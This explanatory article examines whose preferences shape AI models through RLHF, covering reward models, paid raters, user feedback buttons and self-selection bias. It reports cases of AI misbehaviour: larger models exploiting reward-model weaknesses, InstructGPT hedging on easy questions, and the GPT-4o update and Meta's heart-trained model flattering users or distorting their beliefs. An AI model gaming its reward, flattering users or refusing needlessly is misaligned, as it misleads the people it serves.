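# Whose preferences are encoded in AI feedback data from raters and users

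## What is feedback data, and how does it shape a model?

Feedback data are records of people's judgements of what an AI model wrote. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. After this stage, called pre-training, the model tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including any abuse and prejudice, as Coyne explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Developers therefore train it further, in what they call post-training. Some of the qualities they want are easy to check, such as whether a sum is correct, but many are harder, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is polite. For these qualities, developers ask people which answers they prefer and train the model to produce more answers of that kind.

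The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne still describes as dominant. It relies on judging being easier than writing. Someone who can't write a good poem can often say which of two poems is better. Because one model then serves all its users, the choice of whom to ask affects many people who were never asked.

### From one choice to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes sending the same prompt to Claude and ChatGPT in February 2025, asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem was in neat rhyming couplets about a fish with an ocean in her heart. The other was looser, and its goldfish had a three-second memory and hopes of fresh flakes. The prompt has no correct answer, so a person reads both poems and picks one. That pick is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two answers to the same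 prompt is better.

When developers collect comparisons for training, both answers normally come from the same model, which can write something different each time it receives the prompt. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, represent each comparison as four items: the prompt, the two answers, and a label that is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if the second did. The rating interface may have collected more detail than this. Anthropic's early research interface offered an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no tie allowed. According to Lambert, though, nearly everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the data no longer distinguishes a faint preference from a strong one.

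A second model, the reward model, now learns from a large pile of these records. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, a prediction of how highly people would rate that answer. The people never supplied any numbers, only choices, so something has to connect the two. That something is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

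P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a person choosing between answers A and B picks A. The scores of the two answers are rA and rB, and exp(…) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. If A scores one point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 lead to the same prediction as scores of 105 and 104.

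Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the reward model until its scores make the choices people made as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 people picked the rhyming goldfish poem, the best-fitting scores for the two poems are almost exactly one point apart. Because the reward model computes scores from the text, it can also score poems that no person has judged.

The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't compare answers at this stage, so a limited set of earlier human choices can shape any number of new answers.

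Small faults also spread this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. As part of the fix, OpenAI removed a reward signal that favoured the creatures, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor did. A strong model can also stumble on answers that score well without being good. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on one of its openly released models, documents this problem. The larger the model in training, the more it exploited weaknesses in the reward model, so Nvidia's engineers built a bigger reward model.

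Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the same comparisons, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

The Bradley–Terry formula contains two scores and nothing at all about the person choosing. Suppose the 73 people who liked the rhyming poem were all over fifty, and the 27 who didn't were all under thirty. Or suppose instead that all 100 people were torn, and each would pick the rhyming poem about 73 times in 100 if asked again and again. These are very different situations. In the first, a sizeable group has a settled taste that the higher-scoring poem offends; in the second there is no disagreement between people, only wavering within each of them. The formula produces the same one-point gap for both. (Across many answers, and under simple conditions, its scores put them in the same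 order as a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it.)

Cai and Li say that the probability in such a model should be read as the share of the whole human population that prefers the first answer. That reading assumes the data represent everyone, but the calculation gives only the share among the people who were asked, weighted by how often each responded.

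### Raters, users and model judges

Some feedback comes from paid raters, also called annotators or labellers, who work for the developer or for a data company under contract. They follow written instructions that outsiders seldom see. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Lambert puts a typical data contract at around $500,000 and says much of the first batch is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

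Users give casual feedback when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two answers that ChatGPT occasionally shows them, or vote on Arena, a public site that ranks models by visitors' comparisons. A user knows better than a paid rater what her question was about, but she may choose an answer carelessly. Companies can check paid raters by slipping in test questions with known answers. Cai and Li point out that companies can't do this with users, because users decide what to ask.

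The remaining source is a model judge, an AI model that rates answers in place of a person. Model judges often learn from people's choices. Nvidia trained the judge for an earlier model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a collection of human annotations called HelpSteer3, a subset of the votes on Arena, and artificially generated safety examples. Its ratings therefore reflect the preferences of some paid annotators and some Arena visitors, even though those people never read the answers it rates.

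Human judgements can reach a model even more indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, has a stage labelled RLHF for which its developers collected no human labels. They used a reward model that another team had released, and took prompts from an older set of human comparisons without training on the comparisons. Any human judgements behind that reward model were collected by other people for their own purposes. The term "RLHF" in a technical report is therefore no longer good evidence that the developer collected any human feedback.

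### How much human preference is left in training in 2026

Preference feedback makes up a smaller share of post-training than it used to. A growing part of post-training uses tasks that a program can mark without anyone's preferences, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. Developers of open models publish enough to show the balance. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia calls reinforcement learning on checkable tasks the primary stage. It is followed by a software engineering stage and then by RLHF, which is used to improve how the model follows instructions and its "overall interaction quality". For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia trained eleven specialised "teacher" models and had the final model learn from all of them. RLHF is the main method for only one teacher, the one for chat. Another teacher, for following instructions and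 getting facts right, also received some RLHF data, partly to keep its answers helpful while it trained on narrower tasks.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek replaces the conventional reward model for hard-to-check tasks with written marking criteria and a model judge. The judge is the same model that is being trained. DeepSeek says this works with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". But whoever writes the criteria takes over some of the raters' power to define a good answer.

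The use of human preference data will not necessarily fall to zero. In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) listed "newly collected preference data" among the ingredients of Nvidia's latest chat training, so at least one large developer was still buying or gathering more. Whose preferences a model learns matters most for its tone, its manner, what it treats as helpful, and what it does when a question has no agreed answer. Human preferences still shape these behaviours, because a test suite can check whether code runs but not whether a reply to a grieving person was kind.

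Much less is public about the feedback data used for the best-known closed models. The EU's AI Act has led developers to publish summaries of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". It says that training may also include chats when a user presses a feedback button or otherwise agrees, as well as data from employees' use of internal versions. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both include "human-preference data" in the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google also says it trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps.

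OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has no separate entry for preference data. In it, the company says that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding product, and that its vendors and experienced professionals create data for it. The system card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.5*, mentions information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which could cover preferences and many other kinds of data.

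None of the three EU summaries gives the number of comparisons or describes the people who made them. A California law on training data, AB 2013, has not supplied this information so far. The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's filing under the law as a short summary that touches on each of the twelve required categories. Outsiders can establish that human preferences go into these models, but not how many or whose.

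### Representativeness, participation and influence

People who complain that feedback data don't represent the public may mean any of several things. A developer might, for instance, want its model to suit adults in Canada.

Representativeness is how closely the people who provide the data resemble the population they are supposed to stand for. If the developer hires 200 raters who are all recent graduates living in Toronto, the data are unrepresentative, however carefully each rater works.

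Participation concerns who in the population gives feedback. Suppose the developer replaces its raters with a thumbs-down button shown to every user in the country. Everyone can now take part, but the people who press the button are mostly annoyed. A farmer in Saskatchewan who found her answer adequate closes the window without giving feedback. The data would still be representative if the silent users wanted the same things as the vocal ones, but the developer can't tell from their silence whether they do.

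Influence is how far one person, group or company can move the result compared with others. If one user presses the feedback button forty times a day, another presses it once a year, and every press counts equally, the first user has thousands of times the second's weight. The developer may have the most influence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and that the relative weighting of these signals shapes how the model behaves. A developer could therefore recruit a perfectly representative sample of Canadians, get an answer from every one of them, and still give their preferences only a twentieth of the total weight.

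Each fault needs a different fix, and collecting more data of the same kind fixes none of them. The faults are also hard to diagnose, because a record with only a prompt, two answers and a label doesn't show who chose, who declined to choose, or how many other labels the same person gave.

Whether an unrepresentative pool of raters is a fault depends on what the developer wants from it. Coyne separates three roles that raters can play. They may extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to decide, in which case the best raters are those who guess its wishes most accurately, and they need not be a cross-section of the public. They may supply evidence, which calls for expertise if the question is whether an answer is true, and for something like an opinion poll if the question is what a community finds offensive. Or they may hold some authority, so that their choices bind the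 developer even where it disagrees. Only a random or representative selection could give them that authority, and in Coyne's view the developer would probably have to consent to it too. He finds that RLHF researchers rarely make explicit which role their raters are meant to play.

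## Who are the paid raters, and whose judgement do they apply?

Most of what outsiders know about paid raters comes from papers that developers published between 2020 and 2022, when rating teams were small and companies still described them. OpenAI's researchers surveyed 21 of the people who compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and found a range of nationalities, though they were more likely to be White and American. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an early chat model, reported that its crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) might not fully reflect the model's users, and that too many were aged 25 to 34. According to *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a review of this research, the people giving feedback were overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees.

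A rater's background matters less if she is applying somebody else's standard. A graduate in Manila and a Texan may give nearly the same answers if both follow the same detailed rulebook from San Francisco. Whose judgement the data reflect therefore also depends on how much discretion the developer gave its raters. OpenAI and Anthropic both published this information about their raters in 2022, and they had made nearly opposite choices.

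### OpenAI's labellers and their entrance test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. The researchers kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with it. They put the English share of the data at about 96%, but estimated that the true share might be 99% or more.

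Nineteen of OpenAI's contractors answered a voluntary survey. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what five AI companies have published about their training, places 53% of the labellers in Southeast Asia, but that figure is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. OpenAI published no pay rate and reported only that 17 of the 19 thought the pay was fair and the other two were neutral.

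OpenAI screened candidates with a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several model answers to the same prompt. OpenAI measured how often their flags and rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively cover many groups, but for legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic group. The final choice was subjective, with soft cut-offs at 75% agreement and six out of seven for the written replies.

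So the labellers who were hired already tended to judge as the researchers did, and the job brought their judgements closer still. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and said they were not claiming that they, their labellers or their customers were the right source of preferences.

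The instructions shaped the data independently of the labellers' own tastes. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions could favour a helpful but risky answer during training and reject it in the final evaluation without changing her mind. Labellers were also told to reward humility about what one doesn't know. The researchers suspected this was why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions, such as when it was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin and answered that too many factors were unpredictable.

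Customers had some influence too, because they wrote about four-fifths of the prompts for which labellers ranked answers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The labellers couldn't see where a prompt had come from or how the customer would use the reply, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. They too preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, and they agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened labellers did (77% of the time against 73%). The researchers also divided the labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and had it predict the choices of the fifth. It was right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers from the groups it was trained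 on. The screened labellers' choices were evidently not very unusual, but this is weak evidence about contested questions, because almost anyone would prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't. An agreement test could still weed out people who differ from the researchers about, say, jokes on religion, and their absence wouldn't be noticeable in an average taken over mostly uncontroversial requests.

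### Anthropic's crowdworkers and their own intuitions

Anthropic's researchers did not want raters who were just like them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they recruited US workers from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These workers held the site's "master" qualification, which is granted for a good record on MTurk, not for a university degree. The researchers settled on US workers after trying MTurk workers from other countries and finding their data worse, a judgement based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. Chalkidis reports that 68% of the workers were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Anthropic later hired through Upwork as well, where it could pay by the hour instead of by the task.

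The researchers read workers' conversations with the model and kept the workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well and asked interesting things would also judge well. They did not select for agreement, and they largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In the conversations about harm, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two answers. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more strictly checked dataset.

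When the researchers measured agreement afterwards, they and the workers had picked the same answer only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That would be a failure if the company wanted workers to reproduce its own judgement, but it would want some disagreement if it was seeking judgements it couldn't have produced itself. The figure doesn't separate considered disagreement from carelessness. The researchers had told workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Only about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the early data.

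### What developers stopped saying

Neither company has published a comparable account of its raters since. Chalkidis reviewed the documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found nearly all the detail in the early papers. OpenAI gave no information about hiring for GPT-4 or its successors. Anthropic disclosed for Claude 3 that it uses several "data work platforms", which find and manage the workers. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 but did not say how many people made them or what their backgrounds were. It described testing whether candidates agreed with its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics, though the tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Google mentioned considering diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects but did not specify whether any of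 them involved preference data. Alibaba published nothing about its raters.

Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the silence, including commercial secrecy, a shift of interest towards reasoning and other new abilities, and the growing use of AI feedback. He also points to journalists' reports since 2023 that companies send this work to contractors around the world, mainly in poorer countries. If those reports are representative, the typical rater is no longer a young American graduate, but no developer has published the figures needed to check this.

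### Project Lily and the expert rater

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, uses leaked internal documents to describe an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads what the user wrote, summarises what she thinks the user wanted, and then rates and criticises a set of replies. One of the guides specifies that replies should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. The contractors also train ChatGPT to flatter less and to avoid presenting itself as a person.

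These contractors sometimes know more about the user than the InstructGPT labellers did. They may see a summary of the user's "memories" above the conversation, covering what he has used ChatGPT for and sometimes where he lives. OpenAI hides usernames and filters out personal details, though it concedes that some get through. But the contractor still has to guess what the user wanted, and she judges the reply by OpenAI's standard, which can conflict with what the user wants. For example, a user who enjoys praise might well choose a flattering reply that the contractor is supposed to mark down.

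Other OpenAI projects are far larger. According to a document in Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), they can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check the work of others. The checkers look for signs that a colleague has used a chatbot, such as repetitive wording or suspicious speed. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which OpenAI's contractors are told is unreliable, or to tell the colleague which signs they found. Contractors said that dismissals for using AI were common. Each undetected case adds a chatbot's preference to the data as if it were a person's.

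A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that he or she either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, as sabotage. We can't tell from one anonymous account how common this is, but it shows that a recorded preference may not reflect a real one. The problem is much broader than sabotage, because even conscientious raters can give unstable answers.

Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for AI training. Mercor calls its contractors "experts" and says it hires them for their "expertise and judgement". OpenAI has also said that experienced professionals create data for it. Both statements are consistent with a move from general crowdworkers to specialists, but neither company has published what qualifications its raters hold or what share of them are specialists. The move makes obvious sense for some tasks, such as spotting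 a wrong dose, where a pharmacist is better than a random member of the public. But a pharmacist has no such advantage in deciding how warm a reply should be, and a team made up entirely of professionals will judge warmth by professional people's manners.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients with power over annotators often choose the values that the annotators apply.

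### What each role demands

Whether any of this is objectionable depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles (extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence and holding authority), which call for different ways of running a rating project.

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other raters' | A single yes or no is usually enough |
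| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether raters agree with each other | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't use agreement as a test | Keep the percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Don't use agreement as a test | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is one starting point |

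One of Coyne's examples is whether it is offensive for a model to repeat the offensive words in a popular song. Suppose 60 raters in 100 think it is and 40 think it isn't. If the raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, one group has guessed wrong, and the designers can overrule it without giving a reason. If the raters are there as evidence of what the community thinks, the designers need to know about the 60–40 split. A manager who drops the 40 as unreliable, or records only the majority's answer, loses the information the company paid for. If the raters hold authority, their decision binds the designers even when the designers think it mistaken, much as a legislature's vote binds people who voted against it.

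Coyne argues that a developer can't have both the first and the last of these at once. Representatives have authority because they stand for the public independently of the developer, and screening them for agreement removes that independence, even when the final pool looks like the population. Suppose 100 candidates match the public in age, sex and religion. Sixty share the designers' sense of what is offensive and agree with them on 85% of test items. The other forty are stricter and agree on 65%. A 75% cut-off admits only the sixty. The developer can then recruit more people who pass the test until every age group and religion is back at its proper share, but the stricter view will still be missing. The agreement figures will improve because the people who would have disagreed are gone. Coaching raters with worked examples, or overriding them when they disagree, has the same effect more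 gradually.

Some roles can be combined. Jurors have authority partly because a court picks them at random and partly because they are supposed to get at the truth. Designers may also want their raters to track something other than the designers' own opinions, such as what a particular community finds hurtful. Coyne thinks OpenAI mixed incompatible roles when it tested candidate raters for InstructGPT on their agreement with the researchers and also asked which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. OpenAI could reply that its researchers wanted raters who recognised what different groups find hurtful, but 75% agreement with the researchers was a poor test of that unless the researchers already knew.

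Coyne also criticises Anthropic's 2022 project for running a Slack channel in which, he says, researchers discussed hard cases with workers and so diluted their independent judgement. According to the paper's account of the data collection, the channel was meant to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems. On that description, the criticism looks overstated.

Coyne's complaint about vague instructions is stronger. OpenAI told labellers to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A labeller could judge what is "harmless" by company policy, her own opinion or the standards of her community. If labellers interpret the word differently, the reward model learns from ratings that measure different things. Coyne suspects these differences in interpretation are one reason raters so often disagree.

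Coyne's most serious charge is misattribution. A developer might choose people who agree with it, overrule them when they don't, and then announce that experts or representatives of the public had decided how its model should behave. If the model does harm, some of the blame seems to pass to the raters, although the developer never gave up control. Coyne likens this to what philosophers have called "agency laundering". He doesn't accuse a particular company, and OpenAI's researchers did nearly the opposite with InstructGPT by saying outright that the preferences were their own. Other companies have been less careful. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic has described Claude as aligned "with human values" and that Alibaba has written of bringing its models into "harmony with human values". These phrases leave out which humans supplied the values and who chose those people. Most of the developers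 he studied avoid such language.

Coyne would make only some raters representatives. He thinks companies have a fair claim to decide their own product's tone, and that keeping decisions with the developer at least makes it clear who is responsible for harm. He would use experts for medical facts, something like a poll for offensiveness, and representatives with real authority for political controversies, each with its own rating scheme. Using separate schemes would cost more and leave open how much weight each should get when they conflict. Coyne admits that someone would then have to decide who settles that.

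### When a model applies written principles

A developer can avoid much of this by not using raters. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles, a model judge compares answers against them, and the judge's choices replace the raters'. Coyne reports that early studies found AI feedback to be as good as or better than human feedback on standard tests, and much cheaper. These results do not establish whose idea of a good answer the judge applies.

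As with DeepSeek's marking criteria, much of the choice moves to whoever writes the principles. Anthropic presented this as an advantage when it released Claude 2 in 2023, contrasting "explicit values" with values that human feedback sets only implicitly. The argument has some merit, because anyone can read a published principle and object to it, while no one can inspect the intuitions of some MTurk workers in 2022. But the change also transfers a lot of power to the company, which had let crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant and now wrote down much of the answer itself. Anthropic drew some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which it called "one of the most representative sources of human values we could find", because people from different legal and cultural traditions had drafted it and every UN member state had ratified it at least in part. Anthropic still chose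 the document and decided which parts to use. And broad support among governments for a right to privacy doesn't settle whether a chatbot should be blunt with someone whose business plan is bad. Other people, including members of the public, could write the principles without changing the rest of the method.

The rest of the choice depends on how the judge interprets the principles. If a principle tells it to prefer the less offensive answer, the judge decides what is offensive from patterns in its training. Coyne says these patterns may reflect independent moral thinking, a community's standards or some mixture of the two. Nobody chose that community, which consists largely of the people who wrote the judge's pre-training text, along with any raters whose choices later shaped the judge. The Nvidia judge, for example, learned from paid annotators and Arena visitors. In Coyne's terms, the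 method combines an extension of the designers' judgement with evidence, or perhaps authority, from an unidentified group. He thinks this mixture often makes no sense when the judges are people.

Using a single judge also hides disagreement. A developer with several raters can show them all the same pair of answers and see whether they disagree, though for InstructGPT, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons to save money. A model judge can attach a probability to its verdict, but a 60% chance that an answer is offensive measures the model's uncertainty and needn't match the share of people who would be offended. If the developer later switches to a newer judge, the verdicts can change even if the wording of the principles stays the same.

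## Which users give feedback, and what do their votes reward?

Users rate answers without guidelines, so their feedback is closer to people's own preferences than paid ratings are. A user may press thumbs-down because the answer was wrong, or just because she didn't want to hear it. But few users leave feedback, and there is little reason to think that those who do are typical.

### Buttons, tests and leaderboards

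ChatGPT had three feedback features in May 2023, when Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed its users for *Constraining Participation* (2024). Users could give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write a comment, or ask for a second answer and mark it as better, worse or the same. A year later, OpenAI also offered a menu of complaints after a thumbs-down and sometimes asked users to choose between two answers. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart. All these features record one person's view of one answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu object that ChatGPT's features discourage users from discussing answers with each other, don't let them revise their feedback, and give no say to people who don't use ChatGPT.

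Companies also run A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets a new version of the model while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. The usage data also covers users who never rate anything, since it includes whether they come back the next day.

Arena, formerly LMArena, collects votes through a public website. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one, declares a tie or rejects both. LMArena reported tens of millions of these comparisons, covering more than 400 models. It doesn't pay voters and argues that their votes are good because they come from real interest. It also shares some of the data with the models' developers, who can test unreleased models on the site. Arena votes can therefore affect training both directly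 and through developers' desire to rank well.

### Who uses chatbots, and who rates them

The best public description of a chatbot's users is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It reports 700 million weekly users in July 2025, around 10% of the world's adults. Among active users whose first names indicated a gender, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first months after the November 2022 launch to 48% by June 2025. Use was growing faster in low- and middle-income countries. Among users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages. The message samples exclude business customers, under-18s and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats.

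ChatGPT's users now look more like the public than they did, at least by sex, but we don't know whether the users who rate its answers have changed in the same way. Cooper and Zafiroglu noted in 2024 that the number and characteristics of the users who give feedback were not public, and OpenAI has still published no breakdown of them. LMArena calls its voters diverse and says they include experts whom labelling firms can't hire, but it gives no figures for their age, country or occupation.

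A few studies of other products show how rare feedback can be. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers took about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations contained a rating. The researchers say this is because developers have no motive to interrupt their work. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta AI receive a heart. Users of an experimental Meta chatbot described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) liked far more of its messages, between 3.4% and 4%, but many of them had presumably come to try out a research project. No comparable figure is public for ChatGPT.

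Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey gives some idea of who the raters are. Its 526 respondents came from social media, AI forums and a paid survey site, and most had left feedback at some point. Daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users. More than half of the people who used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least about half the time they used ChatGPT. Google's logs would look very different if most people did this. Even allowing for some exaggeration, the survey seems to have reached a group of habitual voters. About a third of the 78 respondents who had never left feedback said they didn't know they could.

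### How silence distorts a tally

Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 700 are satisfied with it. Satisfied people rarely bother to vote, so only 1% of them do, compared with 5% of the dissatisfied. The company gets 7 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down, an approval rate of 32%, although 70% of readers were satisfied.

This is self-selection: people choose whether to vote, and their reasons are related to what the company wants to measure. Self-selection multiplies the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied readers, 700 to 300, by the ratio of their response rates, 1 to 5, which gives 7 to 15. A larger sample doesn't help, because with a million readers the company gets 7,000 thumbs up and 15,000 thumbs down and becomes much more confident in the same wrong ratio. To correct the tally, it would need to know how often each group votes, which it can't work out from the votes.

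Comparing two versions of a model is safer. If a better version satisfies 750 readers in 1,000 and the response rates stay the same, measured approval rises from 32% to 37.5%. That is still far below the true 75%, but the company correctly learns that the new version is better. The comparison fails when the new version changes who votes. Suppose it satisfies the same 700 people but is so effusive that 2% of them now vote up. With 14 votes up and 15 down, measured approval rises to 48%, although no more people are satisfied.

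The bias also won't always run against the model. Nam and colleagues used software to detect feelings in what the Google developers typed next, and found negative remarks in about 7% of turns and positive ones in about 1%. Chatterji and colleagues did something similar for ChatGPT and found that by July 2025 satisfied follow-ups were more than four times as common as dissatisfied ones. Some of this difference may reflect the products or the detection software, but a correction that suits a coding tool could be wrong for a general chatbot. A correction may also go out of date. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, raises the possibility that as models improve, users have fewer plain failures to complain about, so emotional and personal conversations make up more of the feedback.

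### What Meta's hearts rewarded

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart. They then used it to train versions of a Llama model, alongside two conventional reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, that had learned from annotators' comparisons. The version trained with a small weight on the heart predictor received 9.7% more hearts from real users than the baseline. A version with three times that weight received 28% more, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

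Users tended to give hearts in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The more heavily trained version started saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, in some conversations at every turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The heart predictor sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

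On the helpfulness measure, the lightly trained version fell by 4% and the heavily trained one by 16%. That measure came from annotators' comparisons, so the result partly reflects a disagreement between annotators and users. The users who sent hearts preferred the cheerful version, which was worse by the annotators' standard. Han and colleagues think that annotators' priorities often differ from users', so they might not regard the whole fall as a loss, but they still preferred the smaller weight.

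### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

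Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the shift once they were combined. It said thumbs ratings were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

Before launch, the model did well in automated evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, and none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about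 a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a blunter explanation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two explanations are compatible, since giving too much weight to thumbs ratings could have caused most of the problem while the other changes made it worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that people in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to the flattering version. After the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. One of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential.

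Self-selection may explain why the complaints were so loud, but it can't easily explain the A/B test results, because the test counted return visits whether or not users voted. The people in the test probably liked the model. OpenAI mistakenly treated that as evidence that the model was good for them, but a user may well press thumbs-up when a chatbot calls her plan brilliant and then resign from her job because of that praise.

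*Who's in Charge?* looked for Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by agreeing that her family was conspiring against her. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Most users who appeared to have acted on a distorted belief still held it. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and many of them regretted it immediately. If they gave a thumbs-up before sending the message, that feedback wouldn't reflect their regret.

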